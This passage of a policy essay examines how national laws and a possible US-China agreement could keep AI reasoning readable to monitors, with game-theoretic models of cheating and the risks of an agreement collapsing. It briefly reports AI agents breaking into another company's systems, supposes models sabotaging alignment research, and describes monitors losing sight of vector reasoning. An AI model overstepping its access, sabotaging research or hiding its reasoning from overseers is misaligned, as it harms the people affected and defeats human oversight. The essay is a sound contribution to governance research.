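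| White House accord | No | Let an auditor check that its monitoring still worked |
| California and New York laws | Yes | Publish a risk assessment and report any incidents |
| EU code of practice | Only on companies that sign | Report on the model to the AI Office |
| EU logging rules | Yes, for high-risk systems | Make sure the system keeps adequate logs |

None of these measures would clearly prevent the switch, but they would make it more visible, particularly in Europe. Visibility is most useful while the tax is small enough that a company could easily change its mind.

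### When a national rule is no longer enough

A law can support a larger tax than a pact because it binds every developer in the country. Suppose the nearest domestic company outside a pact is three months behind the pact's members, and the nearest foreign developer is nine months behind. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the pact can support a multiplier of about 1.6. A national law would also bind the domestic company, leaving the foreign developer as the nearest competitor outside the rule, so the limit rises to about 3.8.

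A government can raise the limit further by applying its rule to every model sold in the country, wherever the developer is based. Suppose readable reasoning adds $50 million to a company's computing bill, and customers switching to foreign rivals would cost it another $60 million in profit at home and $40 million abroad. If the rule covers only domestic developers, the company loses $150 million. If it also covers foreign models sold in the country, the company keeps its customers at home and loses $90 million.

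Foreign developers will probably adapt their models to keep selling in large markets like the United States or the European Union, but they might leave a small country. A sales rule also can't restrict a model that a foreign company never sells. A developer abroad could use an unreadable model internally to speed up research, then sell a readable model improved by that research.

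## When an international agreement is needed, and what happens if it breaks down

A US law alone could probably keep AI reasoning readable if readable designs needed less than about twice the training compute of unreadable ones. If they needed well over three times as much, Chinese developers could overtake American ones by using an unreadable design, and the United States would need an agreement with China. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but their public statements don't appear to mention readable reasoning. Even a successful agreement might last only a few years, and if it collapsed, developers could suddenly use every design they had held back.

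### How a national rule leaks

A company could escape a national rule without moving its headquarters by having a foreign subsidiary train the model in a rented data centre abroad. US chip controls have a similar gap, because Chinese organisations can rent computing power in other countries. The Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on this in November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). To close the gap, a rule on readable reasoning would have to cover a company's models wherever it trained them. Even then, the rule couldn't easily stop engineers from joining a foreign rival and taking their knowledge with them.

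If the rule doesn't apply to foreign developers, they can openly adopt the cheaper design and gain an advantage because their American rivals have given it up.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, spread a design further. The published files show how a model's layers connect, so other developers can copy the architecture, and companies can run the model without training it themselves. A government could ban businesses from using a latent-reasoning model from abroad, but it would struggle to stop individuals. Training a copy also gets cheaper quickly. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $28 million in two years.

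### How far a US rule would reach

According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, companies in the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in frontier AI. The reach of a US rule therefore depends mainly on how closely Chinese developers follow American ones.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower to find out how long rivals such as the United States and China could keep an agreement to pause AI development. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that the follower is four to eight months behind, which is based on judgment rather than measurement.

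At the sixfold rate, a follower four to eight months behind could catch up by adopting a design with a multiplier of about 1.8 to 3.3. The highest training multiplier in the published experiments is 1.7, just below this range. On current evidence, then, a US rule could survive without China's participation, but not if the gain were tenfold, as safety researchers guessed in the 2025 survey.

Chinese developers don't seem to have switched to latent reasoning, at least in the models they publish. OpenAI's monitorability tests in late 2025 included two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model, because both let outsiders read their full CoTs. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper on those tests, reports that OpenAI's models tended to be more monitorable than the outside models, which also included one from Anthropic. But the tests came before GPT-6 Astra, and the best-known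 step towards latent reasoning since then has been American.

Gan's model suggests another reason a US rule might hold for a while. In it, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, or ideas that spread from the leader. Its own research is only about 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at the same level of capability. If American companies don't develop latent reasoning, Chinese companies can't copy it from them.

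Those percentages depend on the assumed lag and other guesses, though, and they may understate China's own work on these designs. Two of the largest public tests in this field, Nanbeige's looped model and WeChat AI's experiments with extra hidden computation, come from Chinese companies.

### Which countries would have to take part

An agreement could start with the United States and China alone. At the sixfold annual rate, a country two years behind the frontier would need a multiplier of 36 to catch up, so its absence would do little harm at first. France, where Mistral is based, would have to join early only if its developers were much less than two years behind. The membership of countries with large data centres would also matter, because a company from a member country could train a forbidden model in a country that hadn't joined.

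Gan notes that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they share a large stake in the result. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit strategic arms between themselves, whereas the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, involved nearly every country.

An agreement on readable reasoning might begin with a few countries, like an arms treaty, and later need as many members as the Montreal Protocol. As training gets cheaper, more countries will be able to build models as capable as today's best. The leaders will have better models by then, but today's best agents could already break into other companies' systems, so a country that built equally capable agents with unreadable reasoning could still cause harm abroad. Members could press such countries to join by refusing to sell them advanced chips.

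### What the United States and China stand to gain and lose

Both countries would benefit from being able to explain accidents. Suppose American AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack by the US government. The agents' CoTs could help show that no one had ordered it, although the United States would still have to convince China that the transcripts were genuine. If the agents had reasoned in vectors, even American officials might not know why they did it.

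At talks in Shenzhen in November, Chinese President Xi Jinping also called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A government that supervises its companies closely has another reason to want models whose reasoning officials can read.

But China has a strong reason to defect, because its developers are short of advanced chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the best that China could buy with a licence, and that China's own chips were probably many years behind. For a developer that can't buy more chips, a training multiplier of 1.7 is as useful as having 70 percent more of them. American companies can more easily make up for an inefficient design by buying more chips, so the same rule would be harder on China.

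The United States could offset this by selling China more chips. A Chinese developer with 100,000 chips would need another 70,000 to make up for a multiplier of 1.7. But the extra chips would be just as useful for breaking the agreement, and US policy is moving in the opposite direction.

American officials might break an agreement to protect their country's lead. Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. The Cairo Review describes a common belief, particularly among US policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first builds something like AGI will win the competition between the US and China. An official who believes this will value a few months' advantage very highly and expect the other government to do the same.

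The United States and China have little trust on which to base an agreement. Shortly before President Trump visited Beijing in May, the White House accused Chinese organisations in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

### Official talks and proposals

The official account of the May meeting mentioned "standard guardrails" for AI. The Next Web reported that the two governments hadn't said on the record what these would cover, and that the meeting had produced no working group or signed text.

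In September, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both sides. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

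Bessent also hoped to discuss standards for testing large models, the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Testing standards may be the best opening for readable reasoning, because officials could agree to include monitorability tests without either country having to reveal an architecture or give up a design.

At the Shenzhen talks, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). But he said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures (RIA Novosti, *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ*, 2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to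 keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Pachocki wants governments to go much further and make international coordination on AI development a top priority. An international body that enforced the mandatory safety standards he proposes could apply the same monitorability test in every member country, so no company could gain by choosing a lenient regulator. But the body would have only the powers its members gave it, and Trump's position suggests that the United States would not currently give it many.

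Researchers have drafted more ambitious agreements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would limit dangerous research and the scale of training. Gan's paper examines Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which the two countries would reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Inspectors would count chips, and companies could train models only in audited data centres.

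A ban on unreadable designs would restrict both countries less than either plan, because they could keep building more capable models. But it would be harder to check than a limit on training.

### Why an architecture is harder to observe than a data centre

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it. A government could track shipments of chips or require chips that monitor their own use. Large data centres would also be hard to hide from satellites because they take up a lot of space and use a lot of electricity.

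None of this reveals how a model reasons. Engineers can change an architecture by editing code, without adding a chip or altering the building. The vector feedback that Wang and colleagues tested, for example, takes so little extra computation that an inspector couldn't detect it from a data centre's electricity use.

The inspector would need access to the code itself. Anthropic is already wary of sharing architectural details with independent evaluators, and a government would worry much more about inspectors from a rival country.

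Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspecting AI architectures would pose a considerable threat of this kind. If a follower gets most of its progress from the leader's ideas, as in Gan's model, an inspection that leaked a design could shrink the leader's lead.

Openness would also require American companies to reveal more than they do now, compared with Chinese ones. Chinese developers that publish their models have already revealed their architectures, and anyone can calculate the depth. The leading American companies keep theirs secret, so Chinese officials would have less evidence of American compliance than American officials would have of Chinese compliance. American officials still couldn't be sure, because a Chinese company could publish a readable model and use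 a latent one internally.

Inspectors don't have to catch every violation to discourage cheating. In Gan's main example, each country scores 2.5 if both comply and 3.2 if it cheats without the other finding out in time. If the other country does find out in time, it resumes the race, and the cheat scores 1. With a probability p of timely detection, cheating is therefore worth

3.2 − 2.2 × p

This equals 2.5 when p is about 0.32, so a one-in-three chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable. If a government cheated anyway, about two thirds of its attempts would still succeed. Counting chips might detect cheating that often, but inspecting code that the other country supplies might not.

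Detection also has to come soon enough to be useful. In Gan's model of a pause, a follower that secretly restarted on the first day would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Computing power keeps doubling every six months even though research has stopped, so a follower that restarted after a year of compliance would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The longer the pause lasted, the sooner inspectors would have to detect a restart, and the more monitoring would cost. In the main example, the pause stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months.

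That deadline doesn't apply to an agreement on readable reasoning, because the leader would keep advancing too. But the temptation to cheat could still grow as research improves latent reasoning. A follower six months behind needs a multiplier of about 2.4 to catch up. If latent reasoning offered a multiplier of 1.7 today and research raised it by 50% each year, it would pass 2.4 in about 11 months.

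Better technology could make inspections cheaper and less intrusive. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that near-term research could reduce the costs and security concerns of future agreements. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the US government set up a project to develop verification methods, including hardware that can monitor compliance in real time. To help verify an agreement on readable reasoning, the hardware would have to record which program it ran as well as how much computing it did.

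### What a temporary agreement could achieve

An agreement might be worthwhile even if both governments expected it to fail eventually. If it kept reasoning readable for three more years, investigators could use that time to find out why agents had caused accidents, and developers could correct the training responsible. Researchers could also use the written reasoning to check tools that read a model's internal activity. What they learned would still be useful after the agreement ended.

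Developers could meanwhile use readable models for their most sensitive work, such as alignment research. They would then have a better chance of noticing if a model was sabotaging the research. As Jan Leike has argued, even a tenfold tax might be acceptable for this purpose.

The value of the extra time depends on whether both countries use it. In Gan's simulation, a 24-month pause leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe if the danger ends once the first country finishes developing the technology. The chance rises to 79 percent if the other country also finishes developing it after doing less safety research. These figures depend on assumptions about risk that may be far too high or too low, and Gan's pause stops capability research, which an agreement on readable reasoning wouldn't. But the difference between them is a good reason for the countries to share monitoring methods as part of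 any agreement.

### If a tenfold gain arrives all at once

The main objection to preserving readable reasoning only temporarily is that the end of the agreement could be dangerous. Once it collapsed, competing developers would rush to apply large amounts of computing power to designs they had avoided. Capability could then rise very quickly, just as monitors lost the ability to read the models' reasoning.

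Suppose latent reasoning could eventually make training 10 times as efficient, while all other improvements together multiplied efficiency by 6 each year. Without an agreement, developers would get the tenfold gain over three years, at a steady factor of about 2.15 a year. With an agreement, they would get none of it until the agreement collapsed after three years, and then all of it within three months. The table shows training efficiency relative to the start.

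| Time | No agreement | Agreement collapses after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 13 | 6 |
| 2 years | 167 | 36 |
| 3 years | 2,160 | 216 |
| 3 years and 3 months | 3,380 | 3,380 |

Efficiency ends up the same in both cases, but in the last three months it rises by a factor of about 1.6 without an agreement and almost 16 after the collapse. A tenfold gain equals about 15 months of progress at the sixfold rate. Developers would make that progress on top of the usual 3 months' worth, for a total of 18 months' worth in 3 months.

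If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, the first large latent model built after a three-year agreement collapsed could use 64 times as much computing power as one built when the agreement began. Companies would have designed their safety tests and security for a much weaker model, and they would have little experience of how latent models go wrong. Without the agreement, they would have spent those three years finding faults in weaker versions.

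The jump would be larger still at the end of a complete pause. After a two-year pause, developers would have 16 times as much computing power for their first new model, on top of any better designs. Under an agreement on readable reasoning, they would have been using their growing supply of chips all along, so the jump would come only from the forbidden designs.

The example depends most on the assumed size of the gain. If the gain were 1.7 instead of 10, the collapse would add only about three and a half months of progress. The example also assumes that latent reasoning is ready for use on the day the agreement ends. If developers had stopped working on it, they would first have to make it stable and adapt it to reinforcement learning, so the gain would arrive more slowly.

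Progress without an agreement might not be gradual, either. A single discovery could produce most of the tenfold gain within a few months, and the agreement would then postpone that jump. If the agreement led researchers to work more on readable designs, those designs might improve faster than sixfold a year, leaving less to gain from switching away from them.

Governments deciding whether temporary preservation is worthwhile would have to compare the years of lower risk with the added danger of a collapse. Suppose each year of unreadable frontier models adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, so three years of readable reasoning avoid 6 points. If the agreement has an even chance of collapsing suddenly, the collapse would have to add more than 12 points to make the agreement a mistake. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a government that thinks unreadable models are dangerous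 can reasonably reject a temporary agreement over the risk of collapse only if it also thinks a sudden switch to those models would be much worse than a gradual one.

### Making the end less sudden

Countries could reduce the danger by relaxing the limits in stages. They could divide the tenfold gain into four steps of about 1.8x each, six months apart, with each step worth slightly less than four months of progress. Before each step, developers would have to show that monitors still worked on the models allowed by the previous one. If the monitors failed, countries would delay the next step.

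The steps might be hard to define, because feeding vectors back into a model can raise its opaque serial depth a thousandfold in one change. Countries could instead limit how many latent steps a model may take before it has to write something, then raise that limit gradually. Or they could allow latent reasoning in small models before large ones.

Gradual relaxation works only while the countries trust the agreement. If one country caught the other using a forbidden design, it would have little reason to wait six months for the next step. A published end date might make such cheating less likely towards the end. In Gan's model, a follower loses much of the benefit of a secret advance if the leader is due to restart before the follower can catch up. But the date could arrive before researchers had learned to monitor the new designs.

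Delaney and colleagues recommend that outside researchers work on monitoring and controlling the next generation of architectures, in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail. Some of this research has begun. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares the monitorability of models that reason in text with that of models that reason in vectors, and describes several attempts to read the vectors. One method trains a decoder alongside the model to turn each vector into a written reasoning step. Another partly recovers the intermediate results of mathematics problems from the vectors of Coconut and a similar model.

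In another experiment, a researcher gave a Coconut-style model a hidden fault. Testing the model's vectors revealed misaligned reasoning even when its answers looked harmless. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew what to look for. Investigators of a real incident might not, and the model's reasoning could be far longer.

To study latent reasoning, researchers have to build models that use it, which may teach companies how to make those models work. Research that prepares for the end of an agreement could therefore also make the jump larger. Countries could limit this effect by allowing latent reasoning only in models trained with less than a set amount of compute. If the agreement then collapsed, developers would still need time to make the designs work at full scale, and monitoring researchers could use that time to adapt their tools.

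Governments might want to keep a more advanced design in reserve in case the other side cheated. A country with a tested latent model could respond to a violation within weeks, which would make cheating less attractive. But if both countries kept such models ready, each could switch almost immediately when the agreement failed, and the tenfold gain in the example would then arrive all at once.
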